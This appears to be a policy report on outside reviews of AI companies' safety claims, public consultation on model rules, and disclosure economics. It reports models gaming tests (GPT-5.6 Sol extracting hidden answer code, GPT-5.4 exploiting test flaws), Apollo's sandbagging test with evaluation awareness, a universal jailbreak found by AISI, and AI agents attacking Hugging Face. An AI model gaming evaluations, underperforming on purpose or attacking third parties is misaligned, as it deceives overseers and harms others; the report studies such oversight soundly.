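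Anthropic also thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so "not yet" was an honest statement of its best guess. But by leaving out how close the estimate was to a doubling, which was the condition in its threshold, the company made an uncertain judgement look fairly comfortable. This is perhaps the clearest case of an outside reviewer telling the public something the company knew and had not disclosed.

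Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, replied on the day METR published. In his statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the material was commercially sensitive and might help other developers. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including how it measured up to its policy.

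McCandlish's defence supports keeping the details from competitors, but it does not explain the wording of the August report. Anthropic could have written "close to two, and possibly above it" without revealing anything about how it trains its models. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let legislators examine the evidence without publishing it.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and the problem of cheating

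In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tried to measure the model's capabilities, particularly whether it could fully automate AI research. OpenAI gave METR the finished model and a version METR calls "railfree", along with the model's raw written reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about the company's safety claims. METR did not have deep access to OpenAI's internal systems.

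METR usually estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of software task, measured by how long it would take a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. This method did not work for Sol because METR caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

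METR scored these attempts in three ways. Counting them as failures, its standard practice, gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The choice of scoring method alone changed the estimate by a factor of at least 23. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

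METR nevertheless concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the highest threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's framework. It based this on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI progress. The conclusion may well be right, but METR's own tests contributed little to it.

OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the text of METR's evaluation before METR could publish it. METR understood informally that they were checking only for confidential information, and it didn't change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on unpublished information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". It still considered the exercise a valuable way to develop methods, which is a fair assessment.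 OpenAI announced no change to the model in response.

### Government tests and the safeguards of GPT-5.5

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) examined how well OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could carry out cyberattacks and whether its safeguards would stop people from using it for them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the model could complete a simulated attack on a company network in 32 steps, work that AISI estimated would take an expert 20 hours. The simulation had no active defenders, so the result does not show that GPT-5.5 could do the same to a well-protected company.

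AISI's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats a model's safeguards across many different requests. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the testers used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to build software that carried the method from one exchange to the next. A test with simple one-off prompts might have made the safeguards look much stronger.

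OpenAI then updated the safeguards. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, a configuration issue prevented AISI from verifying how well the final version worked. OpenAI said its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the launched version blocked every verified, high-severity cyber jailbreak.

A test against known jailbreaks shows only that a company has blocked the ones it knows about, and AISI had found its jailbreak by searching for a new one. To learn whether the update had made GPT-5.5 hard to jailbreak, someone would have had to repeat the search on the final version and report how long it took. Transformer acknowledges that the new safeguards may be robust, and that OpenAI has other defences, such as monitoring users and banning accounts, but objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that the update worked. The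 Decoder notes that the model was already available in ChatGPT.

The GPT-5.5 test still led to a change, as did earlier government work. In 2024 NIST, the American standards agency, announced that its AI Safety Institute planned to work with its British counterpart, AISI, to give Anthropic and OpenAI feedback on possible safety improvements. In September 2025 NIST reported that both companies had described concrete security improvements resulting from evaluations by AISI and the American institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). OpenAI published its own account in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

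The reports that testers found real problems are credible because a company has little to gain from inventing weaknesses in its own product, even though the agencies and companies all had an interest in presenting the collaboration as a success. The UK AI Security Institute says it aims to inform governments about AI's risks and help leading developers strengthen their systems. It is set up to find flaws that a company can fix, which may be why its work has more visible effects than reviews of a company's overall safety argument.

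### SecureBio and the Hugging Face investigation

Much less is public about SecureBio's pilot review of Anthropic's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, which was still under way in October 2026. SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, so if no review appears, readers won't be able to tell whether SecureBio had nothing to add or Anthropic refused approval.

Transformer reports that SecureBio found GPT-5.5 could help solve laboratory virology problems "above expert level". OpenAI released the model with what it called its strongest set of safeguards to date. A developer can still release a model after a worrying finding about its capabilities, but the release then depends more heavily on the safeguards. The published accounts of AISI's jailbreak are about cyberattacks, so they don't show whether the biological safeguards were good enough.

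METR and Redwood Research also investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by AI agents at OpenAI. On 26 August, METR published its part, a brief investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test would score them.

OpenAI published its own report on the incident, but the investigators could give an outside account of how far to trust the evidence, which the company was badly placed to provide. They disclosed the gaps in the transcripts and how heavily they had relied on AI agents to analyse them. These admissions make the findings less certain, but they also help readers see where the findings might be wrong. In November OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR. It is hard to say how much the investigation contributed, because the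 July attack and the public pledges that followed had already put OpenAI under pressure to sign one.

### Which reviews made a difference?

The table groups the reviews by their visible results. A company may also have changed its plans privately.

| Outcome | Review | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Report corrected or revised | METR on the Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | METR reviewed a second version and expected the public report to follow it |
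| Report corrected or revised | METR on automated research, May 2026 | METR found a miscounted survey answer and expected Anthropic to revise the report |
| Safeguards changed | UK AISI on GPT-5.5, 2026 | OpenAI updated its safeguards; AISI could not verify the final version |
| Safeguards changed | CAISI and UK AISI on OpenAI and Anthropic systems, 2025 | Both companies described security improvements |
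| Conclusion confirmed | METR on the pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | METR agreed that the risk was very low |
| Conclusion confirmed | METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR judged the model below OpenAI's highest self-improvement threshold, despite unreliable measurements |
| Disagreement left standing | METR on Anthropic's research speed, November 2026 | Anthropic promised its own analysis |
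| No clear effect yet | METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack, August 2026 | OpenAI later signed a new agreement with METR, but other pressures were at work |
| No clear effect yet | SecureBio on Anthropic's weapons chapter | Review in progress in October 2026 |

None of these reviews is known to have stopped or delayed a release. Most of METR's work on Anthropic came too late to do so. METR published its review of the February report in May and its review of the August report in November, when people had been using the models for months. Reviews published that late can still improve the next report and perhaps the next release decision.

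AISI's work on GPT-5.5 came early enough to lead to new safeguards, but OpenAI did not have to wait for AISI to confirm that they worked. Transformer has criticized the fact that companies have no obligation to listen to their evaluators. In this case OpenAI did listen, and it judged for itself that it had fixed the problem.

Whether a company acts also depends on the kind of finding. It can act on a jailbreak or a miscounted answer within days, and looks careless if it doesn't. When METR says that a threshold may already have been crossed, Anthropic can dispute the measurement or the meaning of the threshold, and accepting METR's view would oblige it to carry out expensive plans. So far, the reviews have led to quick fixes for particular faults but little visible change in larger decisions. With so few cases, though, this may only reflect how recently companies began allowing reviews of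 this depth.

### What a reviewer's agreement is worth

An independent expert's agreement with a company's claim does not mean the company's reasoning is sound. In its May review, METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low but rejected Anthropic's argument for it. Anyone who read only that METR agreed would have trusted Anthropic's methods far too much.

A reviewer's agreement with a company's claim is stronger evidence when the reviewer would rarely accept a false one. To use invented figures, suppose a reader thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and that the reviewer would accept 95 of every 100 true claims. If the reviewer would also accept 60 of every 100 false claims, because the evidence against them is missing or the tests cannot detect the problem, agreement raises the reader's confidence from 50 per cent to only about 61 per cent (95 ÷ 155). If the reviewer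 would accept only 10 of every 100 false claims, confidence rises to about 90 per cent (95 ÷ 105). A reviewer therefore needs to be able to notice when the company is wrong, as well as being honest.

METR changed its mind about Anthropic's bottlenecks several times in 11 weeks, with frequent help from two staff members who knew the subject especially well. If its access had ended after two weeks, it might have reported one of its earlier views in good faith.

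Test results can also be misleading. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours, then cut it to about 6 after human reviewers disqualified successes the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tests. Tests can also underestimate a model. In AISI's simulated cyberattacks, raising the limit on how much text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and scores were still rising at the higher limit. Results like these establish only a minimum for what a model can do, so a company that needs to show its model is *not* dangerous also needs evidence of the upper limit.

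The evaluation group Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would do badly on purpose when given reason to think that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or remove some of its abilities. The model still answered at least 99.6 per cent of the questions correctly, which suggests that it was not deliberately underperforming. But in 52 per cent of these cases, Apollo saw at least moderate signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment, which makes the high score less reassuring. Apollo saw no such signs in the comparison cases. It could report this only because OpenAI had let it read the model's reasoning.

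Reviewers also rely on much of the same evidence as the company they are reviewing. METR judged GPT-5.6 Sol partly on scores from OpenAI, and measured Anthropic's acceleration largely with Anthropic's own index. If those numbers contain an error, it can mislead both the company and its reviewer, and their agreement adds little assurance. Redaction prevents anyone else from catching the error. According to Rodriguez, METR admits that the public has to rely on METR's judgement about Anthropic much more than would be ideal.

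A reviewer's disagreement is often more informative than its agreement. METR depends on Anthropic for access, but it still said publicly that the company's August report understated the acceleration. Its willingness to disagree makes its agreement elsewhere somewhat more credible, including its view that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low.

Companies also influence which models receive this scrutiny. METR lists 15 model evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of which it produced in partnership with developers. The other three, produced without company involvement, covered DeepSeek and Qwen models from China, which anyone can download. METR can test such models without the developer's consent, but it needs the company's permission to examine an unreleased model or read internal records.

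## Do companies consult the public and affected groups, and does it alter what they do?

The evaluators who found jailbreaks and questioned risk reports are specialists, and most work by agreement with a developer. Companies have also asked ordinary people, but mainly about how a chatbot should answer, such as whether it should write erotica or argue for a political candidate. There is much less evidence that companies have asked the public which dangers should stop a release or what a risk report should contain.

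OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Model Spec describes how the company's models should behave, while a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, deals with risks from their most dangerous capabilities. Public input into the Model Spec does not change the Preparedness Framework.

### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly through Constitutional AI, which teaches a model to prefer answers that fit a written list of principles, called a constitution. Anthropic compiled the first list itself. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to see what list the public would write.

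For *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers kept 275 statements after removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that a constitution could not fulfil, such as for the AI to report crimes.

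The researchers chose statements by their support across two groups rather than by overall popularity. Software sorted the participants into groups with different voting patterns, and the researchers scored each statement by multiplying the estimated rates of agreement in the two groups. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8), just below the effective cut-off of 0.723. A statement with 95 per cent support in one group and 40 per cent in the other scores only 0.38, even if most participants overall agree with it.

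*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a work of legal scholarship, describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly addresses this objection, because a statement cannot score well if either group strongly dislikes it. But the method protects only groups that the software detects, so a small minority spread across both groups could still lose every vote.

The researchers also decided how much of the public's list to use, taking the top 95 ideas because Anthropic's own constitution contained 95. They then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to a model. About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities.

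Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models performed almost identically on language and maths tests, but the one trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists accept that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. On political questions, the public's model gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of Americans across the political spectrum. The researchers think this happened because it declined to give an opinion more often.

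These were research models. The effect on Anthropic's products was much smaller, with one principle added from a list of 95 ideas. In its model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, Anthropic wrote that this principle, on respect for disability rights, came from the research.

### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI consulted experts on the Model Spec before it consulted the wider public. The first draft, published in May 2024, included input from domain experts, according to OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), the company announced a major revision that was partly a response to outside feedback. By then OpenAI was also running pilot studies with about 1,000 people, and it reported that these had informed some of the changes.

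OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) describes a more elaborate exercise, a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All of them could read English, which excluded most of the world's population. Participants read between 5 and 20 invented requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. They did not comment on the Spec itself.

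OpenAI had one of its models rank the same answers by applying the Spec, and found that participants agreed with the model about 80 per cent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The figure measures agreement with one model's interpretation of the Spec, not support for the Spec itself, and OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation.

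OpenAI used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed edits. In one, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes. In the other, a model looked for patterns, drafted changes and kept those that brought the rankings closer together. The researcher could pick up things the automated method missed, such as the value participants placed on recognising indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals. The company did not ask participants whether the final wording matched what they meant.

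One adopted edit clarified the rule on political persuasion. The version of the Spec that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October lets a model write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party, as long as it does not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group.

OpenAI did not adopt two other proposals that had substantial support, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a summary by a company that sells access to AI models. One would have allowed more political content tailored to particular audiences, and the other erotica for consenting adults. The October text of the Model Spec supports this, since it still prohibited targeted political manipulation and, by default, erotica.

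OpenAI had a good reason to reject tailored political content. A participant who ranks one persuasive letter has no cause to consider the effect of sending a million, each adapted to its reader. On erotica, the company said it needed to do more research and product work. Users and developers had been making the same request since the first draft, 15 months earlier.

OpenAI had warned that proposals about rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy, which users cannot override, would be less likely to succeed. The survey could therefore more easily lead OpenAI to clarify a rule than to change one of these limits. OpenAI has since written that many changes to the Spec came from public feedback, including feedback forms and published critiques. Anyone at the company can propose an edit, and a broad group of staff approves the final text.

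The main follow-up was *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a research tool containing about 15,000 criteria for good and bad answers to 986 requests. Participants in the 2025 survey wrote or rated most of the criteria, and the full dataset keeps their disagreements. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is that the answer should avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it, while another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. A condensed version keeps at most four compatible criteria per request, and in this case it omits the one about Islamic context. The researchers warn that the condensed version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

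They tested the criteria on 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before. Individuals preferred the answer that scored better on the criteria a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75 per cent of pairs. The criteria therefore predict the group's average preference fairly well, but any one person's preference only weakly.

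Changing a model's written rules does not necessarily change its behaviour. OpenAI usually writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to three months ahead of its current models. *Collective Constitutional AI* did not directly measure whether its models followed their principles, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how closely models trained this way follow a specific principle. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models from six developers, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an average of 84 per cent for following Anthropic's constitution. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent and scored lower on avoiding political manipulation, the subject of the rule that OpenAI later clarified. Both models are older than the August survey, so these scores cannot show whether the new wording had any effect.

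### Little consultation on safety frameworks

Anthropic's log of changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which runs from the first version in September 2023 to May 2026, lists no formal public comment process, no drafts opened to comment and no published replies. Anthropic shows drafts of its risk reports to its own staff and usually to trusted outsiders whom it chooses. OpenAI's feedback forms and surveys concern the Model Spec, not the Preparedness Framework. xAI published a draft framework before the final version of August 2025, which gave outsiders a chance to respond. But Zhu found that xAI did not explain any of its revisions, so outsiders can't tell whether comments made a difference. Other developers may have consulted people without announcing it.

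The edits most clearly traced to readers are two clarifications in version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, from April 2026. One specified whether the threshold for automated research measured AI progress or researchers' productivity, which readers had said was unclear. The wording mattered because Anthropic and METR later disagreed over that threshold.

In the second clarification, Anthropic stated that it remains free to pause development even when its policy does not require it to. This may reassure readers who thought the policy ruled that out, but it does not restore the pledge to pause that version 3.0 removed. Anthropic wrote that neither edit significantly changed the substance of the policy. It did not name the readers who commented or publish their comments, so outsiders cannot tell whether others asked for larger changes and got no answer.

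Specialists have more opportunities to contribute. The Seoul commitments call for companies to set thresholds with input from trusted actors. Contracted testers also supply findings for system cards, although OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had the final say over its own cards. In October 2025, OpenAI set up an Expert Council on Well-Being and AI, which advises on healthy use of the company's products, but OpenAI remains responsible for the decisions.

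### Reports that nobody asked for

Outsiders can also contact a company first, by reporting a flaw. Software companies have long accepted vulnerability reports from strangers, and some pay for them through bug bounties. AI companies have adapted the practice to jailbreaks. Under plans Anthropic published in October 2024, if a bounty participant found a new jailbreak, staff would start work on a fix, retrain the company's classifiers, and test them against the new method. If no immediate fix was possible, they would adjust the model's instructions in the meantime.

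A working jailbreak is harder for a company to dismiss than an opinion about its policy, because staff can reproduce the jailbreak. But the company decides which flaws qualify for a reward, so a bounty for weapons-related jailbreaks would not cover a disabled user's finding that a model gives disabled people worse answers.

People who look for flaws without an invitation also risk losing their accounts or being sued, because the necessary tests can break a company's terms of service. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow rules for disclosing what they find. Companies would also protect these researchers from losing their accounts, for example by letting independent bodies such as universities vet the researchers.

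A malicious user could claim to be a researcher. Vetting reduces that risk, and a promise that covers only people who follow the disclosure rules would not protect someone who used a jailbreak to cause harm. But vetting favours people with institutional backing over ordinary users who come across a problem.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws, and shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone it might affect. The shared infrastructure matters because a jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others. Without coordination, the finder has to contact each developer separately, and some developers may never hear of the flaw.

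### How much power did the participants have?

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who studied public participation in American city planning, ranked eight forms of participation on a ladder according to how much participants can affect the decision. Manipulation is at the bottom, consultation and partnership are in the middle, and citizen control is at the top. Arnstein regarded consultation without any assurance of influence as tokenism.

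*Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023) sorts the methods known to people in AI companies by the same standard. It places citizens' juries among the forms that give people power, and surveys and requests for comment under "non-participation". That seems too harsh for a survey that led a company to change its rules, so the table counts a survey as consultation if the company considered the answers when making its decision.

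| Case | What outsiders did | Who made the decision | Place on the ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Constitutional AI, 2023 | Proposed principles and voted on them | A formula chosen by the researchers, for the research model; Anthropic, for Claude | Near partnership for the research model; consultation for Claude |
| OpenAI's Model Spec survey, 2025 | Ranked answers and gave reasons | OpenAI's staff | Consultation |
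| CoVal, 2026 | Wrote and rated criteria | Researchers built the dataset; no decision on the Spec depended on it | Below consultation |
| Reader comments on Anthropic's policy, 2026 | Pointed out unclear wording after publication | Anthropic | Informal consultation |
| Flaw reports and bounties | Demonstrated a fault | The company, which decides whether and how to fix it | Consultation, with more leverage if the finder can publish |

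None of these exercises gave participants a binding say over a product or a safety framework. The Model Spec survey and the reader comments still led to changes in a document, despite their low place on the ladder. A higher place wouldn't guarantee a safer model, since a public vote could also loosen a sensible limit. The ladder measures who holds power, which matters most when the company and the participants disagree.

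### Why participation stays small

Groves and colleagues interviewed 12 people between September 2022 and January 2023, nine of whom worked at AI companies. Most of these practitioners could describe only a few participatory projects in any detail. They most often mentioned consulting people outside the company, generally subject-matter experts rather than members of the public.

The interviewees said that participation takes time and money, and that its benefits are hard to quantify. They also said that companies had not made anyone clearly responsible for it, so individual employees took it on with little recognition. Some worried about exploiting marginalised people to make a product look responsible. One had been told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. According to the interviewees, companies also had little incentive to publish what they learned, and one thought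 describing the methods could give away intellectual property.

Twelve interviews are too few to establish how common these problems are, and companies have run larger exercises since. But many interviewees were chosen for their interest in the subject or volunteered because of it, so if even they knew of few projects, there were probably few. The Ada Lovelace Institute, where the researchers worked, favours a wider distribution of AI's benefits but takes no money from technology companies.

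Consulting the public about general-purpose models is harder, and companies cannot solve this just by spending more, because people find it easier to comment on a product with a clear use. One interviewee recalled a public discussion of the benefits and harms of AI models in general that lacked focus and that the company did not find useful. It is also unclear which groups are affected by a model that can write poems, code and medical advice.

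Companies argue for relying on experts partly because experts can judge risks that the public can't. A specialist in biological weapons can tell whether a model's answer would remove a real obstacle to making one, and can discuss dangerous details under confidentiality. Experts may also notice effects that a brief survey misses. OpenAI makes this argument about its own participants, who judged each answer in isolation and did not, for example, weigh erotica against the safety of children. It concluded that consequential changes needed more deliberation and expert input.

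The argument is strong for questions of fact but weaker for questions of value. A virologist can estimate how much a model would help an attacker, but has no special authority to decide how much extra risk other people should accept in return for better software. OpenAI researchers have written that the choice of values for AI systems "requires societal deliberation and collective input". Anthropic's risk reports already contain a judgement of this kind, because the company must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. Anthropic could ask the public about that trade-off without revealing anything about how to make a weapon.

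Participants would need more than a few minutes and a list of preset answers. In a citizens' jury, a small group hears from experts, questions them and deliberates before reaching a view. This costs more per person than a survey, but it largely answers the objection that the public does not know enough.

### What a checkable process would record

If a company opened a draft of its safety framework to comment, it would have to publish three things for outsiders to check whether the comments mattered. The first is the comments, with dangerous details removed, along with the date, the commenter's affiliation and any payment from the company. The second is a reply to each substantive point, in which the company accepts or rejects the point and gives a reason. Hundreds of similar comments could share one reply. The third is a marked-up draft that links each edit to the comments behind it.

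Companies already publish some of the information needed to trace how outside input affects their policies. OpenAI released its survey data and keeps successive versions of the Model Spec online, so a researcher can compare what participants preferred with what the company wrote. But participants never saw the proposed wording, and OpenAI did not reply to them individually. Anthropic published a marked-up copy of version 3.1 and credited readers with two of the edits, but it did not publish the comments or any replies.

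A company's record of a consultation should above all include the comments it rejected, because a company that publishes only the suggestions it accepted will look responsive however many it ignored. For rules about a model's behaviour, the record should also include results from the same test run before and after the rules were edited, because a participant who asked for a different answer from the model gains little if only the document changes.

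## Why would a company disclose what no law requires?

Companies choose how much to say about the comments they reject and the tests that go badly. Economists have studied this kind of choice since about 1980, usually in cases where a seller knows more about a product than the buyers do. Their central result, known as unravelling, is that a firm can have good reason to publish even unflattering facts, because buyers who are told nothing will assume something worse.

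### How silence comes to look like bad news

Suppose there are 100 AI developers whose safety quality runs evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own quality and can either prove it at no cost or say nothing, but it cannot lie. Readers can't tell silent developers apart, so they value each one at the average quality of the silent group. Every developer wants the highest valuation it can get.

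If no developer discloses, readers value each one at the average, 50. A developer at 80 loses 30 points by staying silent, so it publishes, and so does every other developer above 50. The developers still silent are between 0 and 50, so readers value them at 25. Those between 25 and 50 then publish, which lowers the average to 12.5, and the process continues. If every developer below some cut-off T stays silent, readers value the silent developers at T/2. A developer at the cut-off must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so T = T/2, which is true only if T is 0. Every developer therefore discloses except the worst, which gains nothing by doing so.

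*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows that buyers can infer in one step that a product is only as good as the seller's claim guarantees, even if there is only one seller and they have never dealt with it before. In the paper's example, a seller has a box that could hold up to 100 apples and announces that it contains at least six. A buyer should conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven apples could have charged more by announcing at least seven. Similarly, if a developer reports that its model resisted "at least half" of the attacks in a test, a reader should assume that it resisted half.

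Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached a similar result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer's best response is "extreme skepticism", assuming that any information withheld is very unfavourable. The salesman then does best by revealing everything. The result requires that communication costs nothing and that the buyer can detect any withholding.

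Under these conditions, a law requiring disclosure would add nothing to a law against lying, because companies would already have told the public everything. Much of the later research explains why real companies stay silent.

### When disclosure has a cost

A developer may have to pay for an audit before anyone believes its figure, or may help its rivals by publishing it. In the Stanford teaching notes *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, Smith credits Robert Verrecchia's 1983 paper, among others, with adding such a cost to the model.

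Let the cost be 10 points. A developer of quality T that publishes ends up with T − 10, while silence still earns T/2. The developer at the cut-off is indifferent, so:

T − 10 = T/2, which gives T = 20.

Developers below 20 stay silent, and readers value them at 10. A developer at 18 would keep only 8 points after the cost of disclosing, which is less than the 10 it gets by staying silent. A developer at 80 would keep 70, so it publishes. If the cost rises from 10 to 50, the cut-off rises from 20 to 100 and nobody publishes.

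When disclosure costs every developer the same, the cost deters only those with the worst results. A company that cites this cost as its reason for not disclosing may therefore be telling the truth and still have poor results to hide.

Developers as a group also lose by disclosing. Before the expense of disclosing is subtracted, readers' valuations average 50 whether everyone speaks or nobody does, because one developer's gain is another's loss. With a cut-off of 20, 80 of the 100 developers lose 10 points each, an average loss of 8 points per developer. They would have been better off, on average, if they had agreed in advance to say nothing. Each of the 80 publishes because it would look bad if it alone stayed silent. Readers learn from the disclosures, so the expense can still be worthwhile for society.

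### When readers cannot tell who has evidence

A developer may also stay silent because it has no results to disclose. It may never have tested whether its model helps people make weapons, and it cannot convincingly prove that it hasn't. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that this is enough to stop the unravelling, because a developer with bad results can stay silent and be mistaken for one with none.

Suppose disclosure is free again, but only 50 of the 100 developers have evidence. The other 50 have an average quality of 50 and must stay silent. Of the developers with evidence, those below T also stay silent. There are T/2 of them, with an average quality of T/2. Readers value silence at the average of the two groups, and at the cut-off this value must equal T:

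(50 × 50 + T/2 × T/2) ÷ (50 + T/2) = T

This simplifies to T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0, so T is about 41.4. A developer that knows its quality is 35 stays silent, and readers overvalue it by more than 6 points.

Now suppose 90 developers have evidence. Ten silent developers have no results, and 0.9T are hiding theirs, so the condition becomes:

(10 × 50 + 0.9T × T/2) ÷ (10 + 0.9T) = T

This simplifies to 0.45T² + 10T − 500 = 0, and the cut-off falls to about 24.

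| Situation | Cut-off | Developers that disclose | Developers that hide results | Developers with no results | Value of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All have evidence, disclosure is free | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All have evidence, disclosure costs 10 | 20 | 80 | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| 50 have evidence, disclosure is free | 41.4 | 29 | 21 | 50 | 41.4 |
| 90 have evidence, disclosure is free | 24.0 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 24.0 |

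As testing spreads from 50 developers in 100 to 90, the number that disclose their results more than doubles, while the number that hide them barely changes. Because fewer developers are silent for lack of evidence, the share of silent developers that are hiding results rises from 29 per cent to 68 per cent. A company that starts testing therefore makes its competitors' silence look slightly worse, even if it never mentions them.

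When a company clearly has information it doesn't disclose, Smith suggests explaining its silence by the harm disclosure would do to the company. If outsiders can't tell whether it has the information, Smith's suggested explanation is their uncertainty about the evidence. Both situations occur in AI. Anthropic cut evidence from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed because it might help competitors, and nobody doubts that the evidence exists. A small company that uploads a model without a safety section may not have run any safety tests.

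### A duty to test and a duty to publish

A rule that requires companies to test their models can increase disclosure even if it lets them keep the results secret. In the example, raising the number of developers with evidence from 50 to 90 leads another 39 to publish. This effect depends on the public knowing about the rule and believing that companies obey it, since otherwise a silent developer can still pass as one that never tested.

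A rule that makes companies publish whatever they find can discourage them from testing, as Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite argued in 1985. If developers must publish every result, readers know that a silent developer has not tested, and they value it at 50, the average for all developers. Testing then has no expected gain, because a score of 80 would raise that valuation by 30 points and a score of 20 would lower it by 30. If the test costs anything, a developer that cares only about its valuation will skip it.

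Without a duty to publish, the developer can test in private and reveal only good results. Suppose readers still value a silent developer at 50. Half the time the result is above 50, with an average of 75, and the developer publishes it. Otherwise it stays silent and is still valued at 50. Its average value is then 62.5, so a test is worth running if it costs less than 12.5 points. Readers who know that tests are cheap will assume that a silent developer has tested and will value it at less than 50. If testing is free, the unravelling starts again.

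Kolt and colleagues raise the same concern about AI: a legal obligation to disclose safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. They have not measured this effect. Developers also test for reasons unrelated to their valuation, such as finding faults before customers do, so a duty to publish would be unlikely to end testing altogether. It would most discourage tests that a company could easily do without and whose results might frighten people, which are often the tests the public would most like to see. A law could avoid this problem by specifying which tests companies must run as well as which results they must publish.

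### Do people read silence as bad news?

The argument so far depends on readers drawing the right conclusion from silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested whether people do. In their laboratory game, a sender had private information and could reveal or withhold it, and a receiver then acted on whatever the sender revealed. The researchers also asked both sides what they believed, so they could check whether a sender who withheld information had misjudged the receivers or had judged them correctly and taken advantage.

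Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the unravelling was incomplete. How much they withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were right on average. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they received repeated feedback, so withholding was a sensible response.

It takes relatively few trusting readers to change the outcome. Return to the case where every developer has evidence and disclosure is free, but suppose half the readers value any silent developer at 50, as if it were typical, while the other half reason correctly and value it at T/2. If the market's valuation is the average of the two, the cut-off must satisfy:

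(50 + T/2) ÷ 2 = T, which gives T of about 33.

In this example, a third of developers now stay silent. If only a fifth of readers are too trusting, the cut-off is still nearly 17. These shares are invented, because the experiment does not show how many readers of system cards are naive. An evaluator or a journalist who covers AI is probably harder to fool than a participant in a laboratory game.

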